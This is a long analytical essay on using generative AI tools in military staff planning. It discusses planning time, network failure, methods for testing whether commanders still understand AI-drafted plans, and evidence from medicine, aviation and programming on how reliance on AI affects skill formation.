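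Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of choosing targets when AI shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander approving a plan faces a similar problem, but usually has more time than the speed of the tool suggests.

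At the river, for example, the reserve has an hour to spare once the enemy starts building a bridge. If the staff spends the whole hour working out a response, the reserve arrives just as the bridge is finished. If a tool proposes the same response in a minute, the commander can spend ten minutes questioning it and still have the reserve in place about fifty minutes before the bridge is ready. Cutting that minute to a second would make almost no difference. Somebody defending against a missile doesn't have time to question an option this way, but a brigade commander does because the brigade's vehicles take much longer to move.

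The commander will also need some of the time saved to judge the source. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told reporters that tracking how every AI agent performs is a major challenge, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

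### When the network fails

A headquarters that uses the time saved to promise an earlier order risks missing its deadline if the tool stops working. If it has promised an order after 19.7 hours and loses its connection at the start, it will need another 4.3 hours. If it has instead set those hours aside for an extra wargame, it can skip the wargame and still issue the order on time.

The Fort Polk rotation tested part of this risk. Bell's command posts used cables instead of Wi-Fi, relied on the satellite service Starshield, and moved every 18 to 30 hours. He says that they gave off a weaker electronic signal than a rifle platoon and that the opposing force never found them. The captains describe the setting as benign and connected, and warn that commercial models running on distant servers may be unreachable in war. The opposing force was hunting for signals, but the planners' connection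 apparently held. The rotation is evidence that a staff using AI can stay hidden, but it provides little evidence of how well that staff plans after losing its tools.

After Bell saw a squad leader radio someone about ten metres away, he had every infantry unit do its first live-fire runs without digital systems and add them later. In DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), he says of the technology that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it". His method would also work for staffs, which could plan their first exercise by hand. The captains recommend finding out in advance which tools work on a poor connection and rehearsing the planning process without them. They also want models that run on the headquarters' own computers. Such models would work without a distant server but would still need fresh reports.

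Paper copies of the order, the map and the latest running estimates would give the staff somewhere to start, but the headquarters would also need enough people. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs partly because they are easier to disperse and give off fewer signals, but they acknowledge that spare people help a headquarters keep working when a link is cut. A brigade that reduces its staff because AI saves 4.3 hours may be removing the officers who would have to do that work by hand if the link were cut.

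### Speed and central control

Faster planning could also tempt commanders to take decisions away from their subordinates. Drones sent Bell's brigade more than 25,000 reports in ten days, or over 100 an hour, and his staff used AI to process them. A commander with that much information, and a tool that can draft a new order in half an hour, could start directing individual companies. A language model also makes it easy to write tasks for every company in the brigade, although Pitts tells planners to leave the planning to the subordinate whenever only one is involved.

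*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* takes the opposite view, that AI can support decentralised command if armies integrate it thoughtfully, because subordinates need good information to act on their own. This theoretical argument seems right but incomplete, because the same information also lets the commander interfere.

Bell's brigade, for example, used AI heavily but still left its subordinates alone. To avoid detection, companies went silent for four to eight hours at a time, and two of them got 22 kilometres behind the opposing force. Bell says that he and his other leaders had to train themselves to accept not talking to the companies. Fear of detection probably did more to keep the brigade decentralised than any rule about AI, so a commander with secure, constant communications may find it harder to leave subordinates alone.

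Such a commander can limit how much the order prescribes. The staff can tell the tool to give each battalion a task, a purpose and the limits it must share with its neighbours, and then delete any instruction that concerns only how one battalion does its task. In the river plan, the brigade would fix the reserve's position and the signal for it to move, and the northern battalion would choose where to put its anti-tank weapons.

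## Testing whether the commander still understands

The Army's staff college scored how closely AI products resembled human ones, and the Air Force counted viable options. A commander could do well on either measure and still not understand the situation when the plan fails. Checking that understanding requires testing the commander. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, writes that new military systems often have to maintain or improve situation awareness, but operational testers have no standard way of measuring it.

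### Freezing the exercise

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is by far the most studied method. The examiner freezes a simulation without warning, as Kaber and Endsley did with their box-moving task, hides the screens and asks short questions about all three levels of awareness. At the river, the examiner might ask where the reserve is, whether the bridging trucks are a decoy, and where the enemy will be in two hours. The examiner then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation.

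*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and concluded that SAGAT is the best measure available. In 152 studies where researchers had reason to expect a difference in awareness, such as between novices and experts, SAGAT detected it 85.5 percent of the time, and in the 64 studies that followed the method properly, 94 percent of the time. The method requires two or three freezes at random times, each lasting no more than two minutes and containing 10 to 15 questions.

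That leaves 8 to 12 seconds for each question, which is enough for a pilot to give an altitude but not for a commander to explain why the reserve is at the crossroads. A staff exercise would need longer freezes, perhaps one after the order goes out and two during the fighting, and nobody knows whether the 94 percent would still hold. The examiner also has to write new questions for every scenario. A question can give away its answer, because a commander who hears "Is there artillery behind the bridging trucks?" will start to think about artillery.

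The evidence for SAGAT also comes largely from Endsley's own reviews. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that she had estimated the link between awareness and performance by averaging only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Her average was about 0.46 across several measures, including SAGAT. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average was 0.29. Squaring these correlations shows that awareness scores would account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance, rather than 21 percent. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, also found a moderate link. A commander who answers well during a freeze is therefore only somewhat more likely to fight well, so an examiner has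 to test the fighting too.

If an exercise can't stop, the examiner can ask questions while it runs. A caller could pose as the division's operations officer, since such a call would seem natural in a command post. The screens stay on, so the examiner records how long each answer takes as well as whether it is right. According to Moens and colleagues, the best-known version of this method detected expected differences only 64 percent of the time. It also harmed performance or added to the workload in six of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found that SAGAT did. A commander who can see the screens can also look up the answer or ask the AI tool, so the call mostly tests how quickly the headquarters can find information.

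### Why self-rated understanding misleads

The easiest method is to ask commanders how well they understood the situation. Most studies that compared the usual questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, with direct questions about the situation found no significant correlation. People's ratings instead correlated with how confident they felt and how hard they had worked. Ratings may also depend on the result, because people who have just won tend to think they understood the situation.

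In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people answered questions and said how sure they were of their answers. Those who rated their own awareness higher were more confident in their answers but less accurate.

A generative AI tool could make this worse, because a well-written plan may raise a commander's confidence without adding understanding. In the city-council experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people's ratings of their own thinking were also a poor guide to what they remembered.

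The commander's confidence in each answer is still worth recording because it affects how they act on a mistaken belief. A commander who wrongly thinks the northern crossing is real will send the reserve if certain, but may send another drone instead if unsure.

Trained observers can instead rate how well the commander understands the situation. In one study of 14 infantry participants, observers' ratings agreed with scores on SAGAT, a test that pauses an exercise to question participants about the situation. But in medicine, where such ratings are most common, observers tend to rate awareness less consistently than skills such as communication, because they can't see what someone has understood. In a command post, observers would be more useful for recording who told whom about a development, and when.

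### Scoring predictions

A mental model should help a commander predict events, so an examiner can test it by asking for predictions and scoring them. The commander gives each event a probability, and the examiner squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, as in Kornowicz's experiment. Suppose the commander gives a 70 percent chance that the enemy will cross in the south before dawn. The score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the enemy does, and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it doesn't.

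It is hard to do well on this test through fluent language alone, but the test needs many predictions. If 70 percent is the right probability each time, the commander's scores will average 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Single scores vary so much by luck that an examiner would need about 165 independent predictions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 90 percent is the right probability each time, about 20 predictions are enough. The examiner should therefore ask mostly about things a well-informed commander can be fairly sure of, such as whether the reserve will reach the northern site before the bridge is finished.

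Some uncertainty remains however well the commander understands the enemy. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors.

An exercise also tests only the predictions whose conditions come true. If the reserve never moves north, nobody learns whether the commander was right about what the enemy would have done. The officer playing the enemy can write down in advance what he or she would do in each of several cases, and the examiner can score the commander's predictions against those answers. However, the officer may not know what he or she would do until the case arises.

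### Comparing maps of causes

A commander can draw a mental model as a map of factors, such as road conditions, warning time and fuel, with an arrow wherever one affects another. If the operations officer draws a map separately, the examiner can compare the two. Suppose the commander draws 12 arrows and the operations officer draws 10, and six appear on both maps. Together they have drawn 16 different arrows, so the overlap is 6/16, or 38 percent.

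The examiner learns more from the missing arrows than from the percentage. If the logistics officer draws an arrow between fuel and the reserve's second move and the commander doesn't, the commander may be planning to move the reserve twice when it has fuel for only one move, and a polished order wouldn't reveal this.

Two people can draw identical maps and both be wrong, especially if they learned the plan from the same AI draft. The examiner therefore also needs a map from an officer who has studied the scenario independently. People also differ in how much detail they draw. Giving everyone the same list of 15 factors makes the maps easier to compare, but it reminds a commander of factors he or she had forgotten.

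Moens and colleagues mention civilian and military case studies that mapped a whole team's knowledge as a network, but they think such methods still need validation. A quicker way to compare officers' understanding is to ask each of them the same freeze questions. In earlier studies, the overlap between team members' answers predicted how well the team performed.

### Breaking the plan

The test closest to what a commander has to do in battle is to introduce a change that makes the plan fail and ask the commander to fix it. In the river scenario, the examiner might announce that new equipment lets the enemy build a bridge in ninety minutes instead of two and a half hours.

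A commander who understands the plan will see that the reserve no longer has an hour to spare and would arrive just as the bridge is finished. He or she might have artillery ready to delay the builders, or put a company on the southern bank. A commander who doesn't understand the plan might acknowledge the report and leave everything where it is.

Two judges who don't know which plans came from AI can mark the repair separately. They could give up to two points each for finding what has failed, saying what it means for the other battalions, proposing a change that works in the time available, and naming what would make that change fail. They should hear the commander's reasons, because an experienced officer may make a good guess without understanding the plan. A good plan can fail through bad luck, so the judges should mark the repair before anyone plays it out.

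The examiner can also hide an error and see who notices it. The US Federal Aviation Administration tried this with air traffic control instructors, alongside self-ratings, SAGAT and questions asked with the screen on. A planning exercise could include a wrong unit boundary or a movement time an hour too short. This tests whether people check the plan, which they might fail to do even if they understand it.

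Asking the commander to repair a plan with the AI tool off tests what the commander has learned, while doing so with the tool on tests what the headquarters can do when its network is working. An army that expects to stay connected needs both results, because the test without the tool may, on its own, overstate the harm from using it. When the tool is on, the commander should write down a repair before seeing the one the tool proposes.

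Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 90 people recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and others didn't. Everyone decided once, heard the AI's decision and then decided again. The first decisions of people without the information matched the AI's about 60 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 to 95 percent for those who had it. After hearing the AI's advice, all the groups agreed with it about 90 percent of the time. An examiner who recorded only the final decisions would have missed that some people were simply following the advice.

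The AI in this experiment was always right, so agreeing with it was the same as being correct. In a military trial, examiners should compare the commander's answers with the facts of the scenario, because the tool may be wrong.

### Three teams in Norway

In June 2025 Norwegian and Swedish researchers tested an AI tool during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week exercise for master's students at Kjevik in southern Norway. Three teams planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's planning method without AI, another used that method with AI, and the third combined AI with an approach based on systems thinking and design.

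Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) reports that the team following the NATO method used AI continuously. Its members felt the tool gradually gave them deeper insight into the problem, reduced their mental load and supported their decisions better. The design team used AI less, mainly because the tool's format didn't suit its method. The article gives no test scores and says only that joint research papers are "likely".

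The trial is useful evidence about how people work with such a tool, and it showed that researchers can run an experiment inside a staff exercise without disrupting it. The contrast between the two AI teams suggests that a tool built around one planning method may not help much with another.

The comparison can't show whether the AI improved understanding, because only one team used each method and any difference could have come from the people on those teams. Suppose teams took a 20-question test and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, meaning that about two thirds of teams would score within 3 points of the average. Two teams that planned the same way would still differ by at least 3 points about 48 percent of the time.

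The reported insight has the same weakness as other self-ratings. The lower mental load could mean that the tool took over tedious work and helped the staff understand more, or that the staff had stopped thinking about the hard parts of the plan. The first explanation is plausible because, in Endsley, Dixon and colleagues' *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (2024), people operating unmanned vehicles lost about 20 percent of their awareness as their workload rose. A few freeze questions could have helped the researchers tell which had happened.

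Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, tested a language model adapted for planning under time pressure in two studies with 71 participants in total, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI AI can support military planning*. The studies used surveys, observation and focus groups, which are good for finding faults in a tool but can't show how well an officer could repair the plan.

### A trial large enough to give an answer

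In an illustrative trial, commanders finish planning and then answer 20 one-point questions about why the plan should work and what would happen if conditions changed. Questions about facts get a separate score because Moens and colleagues advise against combining scores for different levels of awareness. The scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the trial should detect a 3-point drop among commanders whose staffs used AI.

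Two risks determine how many headquarters the trial needs. The first is that chance alone produces a difference that looks real. Testing at the two-sided 5 percent level limits this risk to 5 percent, counting differences in either direction. The second is that the trial misses a real drop. With 80 percent power, it will detect a true 3-point drop four times out of five.

With *n* headquarters in each of two separate groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 3√(2/*n*). This is the typical amount by which chance moves the difference. To count as real at the 5 percent level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80 percent of trials to pass that mark, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

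3 = 2.8 × 3√(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 3²/3² = 15.7

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but the researchers would have to estimate it from their own small trial, which raises the required sample by about one headquarters per group. Rounding up gives 17 in each group, or 34 altogether.

A trial needs far fewer if each headquarters plans once with the tool and once without. A good commander will probably do well both times, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation between commanders. If the two scores have a correlation *r* of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is

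3√(2(1 − *r*)) = 3√(2 × 0.5) = 3

*n* = 2.8² × 3²/3² = 7.8

Allowing for the small sample adds about two here, so 10 headquarters are enough. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Two separate groups | Each headquarters plans twice |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17 in each | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 17 in each | 15 |
| Detect a drop of 1.5 points instead of 3 | 64 in each | 34 |

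Because each headquarters plans twice, commanders will expect the questions the second time, and the two scenarios may not be equally hard. Half the headquarters should therefore plan with the tool first and half without it, and each half should be split evenly by which scenario comes first. That makes four groups, so 12 headquarters would be better than 10 because they divide evenly into three per group. All the headquarters should have the same number of hours to plan, and their staffs need enough practice with the tool beforehand that the trial doesn't just measure their inexperience with it.

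A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the tool is harmless. Suppose 10 headquarters scored the same on average with and without AI, and the differences between each headquarters' two scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about a 2-point drop to a 2-point gain, so the army could largely rule out a 3-point drop but not a 1-point drop.

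A large staff exercise can supply enough people for twelve headquarters. Swedish Defence University's *Military staff exercise provides unique research opportunities* (2026) reports that Comprehensive Shield brought together about 300 people in April 2026. That is enough for 12 staffs of 25. The central research question that year was how to assemble a multinational staff quickly.

### A half-hour check for one headquarters

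A brigade can't run such a trial on its own, but it can check its commander during an ordinary exercise. An officer from outside the planning team runs the check a few hours after the order goes out. The staff turns off the AI tool and puts away the slides, but leaves a plain map on the table. The commander, the operations officer and one battalion commander spend 15 minutes writing short answers to five questions, without talking to each other:

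1. What is the enemy trying to do, and which reports make you think so?
2. Why is the reserve at the crossroads?
3. Which assumption would ruin the plan if it were false, and how would we find out in time?
4. If the enemy starts a bridge in the south at two in the morning, what will each battalion do in the next hour?
5. Which other plan did we consider, and when would it be better than this one?

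The examiner then announces an unexpected event, such as a report that the enemy's bridging equipment is faster than the plan assumed, and gives the commander ten minutes to change the plan. The last five minutes are for comparing answers. A brief-back covers some of the same material, but the subordinate has to do the explaining.

Nobody has validated this check. The right response depends on who gets what wrong:

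| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| The commander knows where everything is but not why | The commander writes an estimate before seeing the tool's work |
| The commander answers well but the operations officer doesn't | Staff officers draft their own parts of the plan, and the tool criticises them |
| Both give sensible answers that contradict each other | They rehearse together before the order takes effect |
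| The answers are good but the commander can't repair the plan | The staff wargames more surprises by hand |
| The commander repeats a false statement from the tool | An officer traces the facts that matter to their sources before the next briefing |
| Everyone does well | The staff keeps using the tool, and repeats the check when the model changes |

The staff has reason to talk to the commander after one poor result, and to change how it works if the same failure appears in three exercises. Before blaming AI, the headquarters should also run the check after planning by hand.

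The results should also stay out of performance appraisals, or commanders will memorise answers to the five questions. Moens and colleagues pass on a related warning that accident investigators have blamed people for "losing" situation awareness when the fault lay in how information reached them. A bad answer from the commander may be the first sign that the tool left a report out of its summary.

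### What CSET recommends and what armies require

CSET recommends that armies train and qualify the people who operate AI decision tools, through both classroom teaching and experience. Armies could also require operators of tools involved in lethal decisions to pass an exam. The study cites a training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps, as an early model.

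CSET also wants leaders to certify, frequently or even continuously, that whole units can carry out the commander's intent with their AI tools. Units would log how they use the tools and how well they work, and share this data with data scientists, testing experts and operations analysts. Each unit could have a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who would teach others about the tools and report incidents.

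These proposals are sensible, but they might not reveal that a commander no longer understands the plan. Commanders often don't operate the tool themselves, so they might never take the operators' examination. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer but may be unsafe for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice errors and omitted signs of enemy activity. A unit's records could also show faster orders and fewer mistakes while its commander understood less each month. Adding the results of the half-hour check to those records would help to reveal such a decline.

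CSET also wants a central, searchable record of incidents, some of it public. When the study came out in April 2025, the Pentagon was still developing its own process for documenting them. For planning tools, the most useful entries might be near misses. If a tool gives the reserve's journey as forty minutes and a captain corrects it to ninety, the record should include what the tool wrote, who noticed, how long that took and what the captain knew that the others didn't. A list of tool errors alone would help developers improve the model, but it wouldn't show commanders which people they need to keep involved in planning.

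No armed force appears to require commanders to prove that they understand a plan made with generative AI, although the tools have spread quickly. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), reports that every American combatant command had licences for the Maven Smart System by early 2026. It recommends that the Pentagon's chief AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at those commands. Such a team could run the 12-headquarters trial during the commands' existing exercises, with examiners who work for neither the staff nor the company that sells the tool.

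## Keeping planners skilled over a career

A test after an exercise shows how well the commander understood one plan, but it gives little warning of changes in planners' skills over years. If generative AI tools do most of a headquarters' planning, experienced officers may lose skills they no longer practise, and junior officers may never learn them.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced planner who stops practising may get slower and miss things, but still knows what a good plan looks like and can probably recover much of the skill with practice. A captain who has only ever edited a tool's plans never developed that skill. Suppose the tool puts a brigade's reserve behind a town with one narrow bridge. The experienced planner may feel uneasy before working out why, but the captain has no plans of their own to compare with the tool's.

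Armies would notice the captain's problem late, because commanders are former staff officers. US Army colonels usually take brigade command after about twenty or more years of service, so a captain who joins a brigade staff in 2026 might command a brigade in the early 2040s. Until then, officers who learned to plan by hand will be around to correct both the tool and the captain. The brigade at Fort Polk probably owed some of its success with AI to such officers, so its results can't show how a brigade would do without them.

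*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses the term "stock-formation gap" for a limit in current data on AI adoption, which mostly show how people use skills they already have and much less about whether they are forming new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. But an army that measures only how fast its staffs write orders wouldn't know if this were happening.

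### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days but not others.

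In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). On days without AI in the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less thorough. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before it arrived. If they had simply come to depend on the AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. The difference could be chance, but it is a reason to suspect that the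 workload or the patients contributed to the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
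|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the trial could not show that they learned anything lasting from it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, planners who lost their tool for months might recover their skill, but those who lost it for a night would not have time to. The two studies may not conflict, because the Norwegian figures are consistent with a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

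*Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, though three more years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

### What pilots forget

Colonoscopy depends mainly on a doctor noticing something on a screen, so it is more like searching drone footage than planning. Research on pilots is more relevant to planning because it distinguishes manual and visual skills from thinking skills.

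Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with computers that navigate for them. They could still scan the instruments and fly by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

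When the pilots flew an arrival by hand while the computer navigated, the altitudes they missed were off by an average of less than 1,000 feet. When they had to navigate for themselves, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. All 16 pilots had learned this kind of navigation in training, but none still practised it.

Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure a decline directly. But their results fit those of a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained people to fly on instruments, then had them stop for four months. The trainees' hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse. The researchers concluded that people have to practise such cognitive skills often, however well they learned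 them.

Almost everything a planner does depends on the kinds of skills that faded. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 airline pilots, found that groups with different amounts of practice also differed in hand-flying accuracy, but planners rarely need fine motor skills.

Casner and colleagues had an experimenter ask the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered less while the automation was flying tended to do better on the cognitive tasks. Planners who check a tool's reasoning as it works may therefore keep more of their skill than planners who wait for the finished plan. But skill may instead be the cause, since pilots who navigate well may find the flight more interesting.

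### Programmers learning something new

The captain's problem resembles one that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied at the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

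Programmers with access to AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups:

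| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

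Participants chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have learned more whatever they did, and an average of two people is unreliable. Still, those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over the whole task. A captain might also learn a good deal by asking the tool how a reserve works and then deciding where to place one unaided.

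Current AI tools often do the whole job instead of answering questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of tool by having 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students had an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, because they started from better code. When starting code of the same quality was compared, the students who had used the agent did worse.

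With the agent, weak students handed in code as accurate as that of strong students but understood less of it. A commander who judges captains by the orders they write could likewise lose the ability to tell which captains need teaching. The students also preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less, so an army can't expect junior officers to ask for the slower method.

### Why planning is harder to learn

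Planners may get less feedback on their work than programmers, who often see an error message within seconds of making a mistake, or pilots, who can see the altimeter. A planner may take part in only a few large exercises a year, and even then may never learn whether another plan would have done better.

Planners get so few chances to learn that losing some of them to a tool could matter more than it would for programmers, who can write more code the next day. Slow feedback also makes a decline in skill harder to see. But staff officers learn from each other. A captain might spend two years beside a major who knows what to look for, whereas the programmers worked alone for about an hour. None of these experiments measured how much learning from colleagues helps, or followed anyone long enough to show what happens over a career.

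The research on pilots is probably the best guide to what experienced planners would lose, since it tested experts on complicated thinking. The programming experiments are the best guide to the effect on junior officers, but they show only that people learned less in one sitting. The colonoscopy studies are the weakest guide, although they are the only ones that measured professionals at work.

### Coup d'oeil and the case for more practice

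The Prussian general and theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'oeil* for a commander's trained ability to grasp a situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI is eroding this ability. They accept that it is partly inborn, but say commanders develop it through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves. If AI changes the conditions in which officers practise, it also changes how their judgement develops.

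They describe three ways this happens. Officers who keep accepting a machine's recommendations get used to complying instead of judging. Armies that all use similar models lose the variety of thinking that helps people notice deception and surprise. And political and ethical choices end up inside the software, where commanders can't see them.

Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* similarly argues that working out a decision from doctrine trains officers and makes the judgement their own. If a language model gives them a yes or no, they no longer do that work.

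The idea that officers develop this ability through practice fits Klein's research on fire commanders, who recognised situations from long experience. But Brittain-Hale and Soldaat support their claim about habit mainly with findings that people accept 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when these are wrong. Those findings show how people behave while using automation, but not that their own judgement is getting worse. The trial of Norwegian doctors who used AI for months found no significant loss of skill afterwards.

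AI could also give officers far more practice than they get now. Suppose a captain takes part in four full planning exercises a year, or eight in a two-year posting. One half-hour problem a week with a language model would add about a hundred small problems over the same period. The model could vary them by moving the river, removing the engineers or having the enemy cross at a third site, and the captain would have to recognise what had changed. If commanders build *coup d'oeil* from many cases, a hundred small problems might develop it better than eight large exercises in which the captain spends most of the time formatting slides.

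Whether practice problems against a model keep a captain skilled depends on what the captain learns from them. The model that plays the enemy also determines whether the captain's plan works, and it may be wrong. After a hundred problems, the captain may be very good at beating that model but not a real enemy. If every captain in the army practises against the same model, they may all overlook the same enemy trick. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear this effect from similar models. An army can reduce the risk by changing models, having officers play the enemy in some of the problems, and using historical battles, where at least one outcome is known.

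AI can either reduce or increase the amount of planning practice an officer gets. Armies have mostly bought these tools to produce plans faster, so officers will probably practice less unless someone schedules a weekly planning problem for captains.

### Smaller staffs and the posts where planners learn

Proposals to shrink headquarters would affect practice more directly. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) argues that staffs have grown to handle information about air, space and cyber operations, and that each extra officer now helps less and adds more coordination work. In a staff of *n*, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of people might have to coordinate, so a staff of 40 has 780 pairs and one of 20 has 190. AI agents could take over routine tasks and let a smaller command post work faster. Ares & Athena's *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?* asks whether big headquarters can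 survive on a battlefield where sensors can detect almost everything.

Richards and Arrington want smaller, more expert staffs. The biggest cuts would be to the staff who combine intelligence reports and maintain running estimates. Junior officers do much of that work, and many of them learn from it what fuel, roads and enemy guns mean for a plan. If those jobs are cut, the military will need another way to develop experts for the smaller staff of 2040.

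Suppose an army has 180 planning posts for captains, each captain stays two years, and one in three leaves as an expert planner. The army gains 30 experts a year. If it halves the posts and changes nothing else, it gains 15. The army won't notice the shortage for years, because its existing experts will fill the smaller staffs.

This assumes that every post teaches equally well, which is doubtful. A captain who spends two years reciting the percentage of vehicles that work may learn almost nothing. If a small staff gives its two remaining captains real planning to do, they might learn more than four did before. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test alternative staff designs in a pilot headquarters. The pilot should also test what its captains can do without AI when they arrive and when they leave, and compare them with captains from a full-sized staff. Otherwise the new design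 could appear to succeed because of skills its officers learned elsewhere.

An army could also decide which staff work to automate by how much officers learn from doing it. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) warns that too much automation will weaken the critical thinking of Pentagon staff. It divides their work into five stages: receiving a task, assigning it, analysing it, producing a document and following up. A captain learns little from assigning tasks or following up, so an army could automate those stages heavily and leave more of the analysis to people, even where AI is faster.

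### Comparing the remedies

Nobody has tested any of these remedies on planners over several years, so an army has to compare them by cost and by evidence from other work.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning by hand first | Course hours | Moderate for learning in one sitting | Staff college may come too late |
| Regular exercises without the tool | Staff time | Moderate, from pilots | Nobody knows how often planners need them |
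| AI as tutor or opponent | Low for each problem | Mixed | Officers may learn the model's habits |
| Qualification before use | Examiners and repeat tests | Weak and indirect | Finds skill but doesn't build it |

*Planning by hand first* is for junior officers. Many officers attend staff college as majors, when they may already have planned with AI for years, so hand planning should start in the courses captains take. Chen and colleagues argue that beginners learn complicated material better from good examples, so rather than start from a blank page, a captain could study a sound plan, explain why it works and then make one for different terrain.

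There is also some evidence against keeping AI away from beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and doctors who had learned without it, and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later examinations. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily have come from the individuals. Doctors may also learn from AI that points out growths during an examination in a way that planners do not learn from AI that writes the whole plan.

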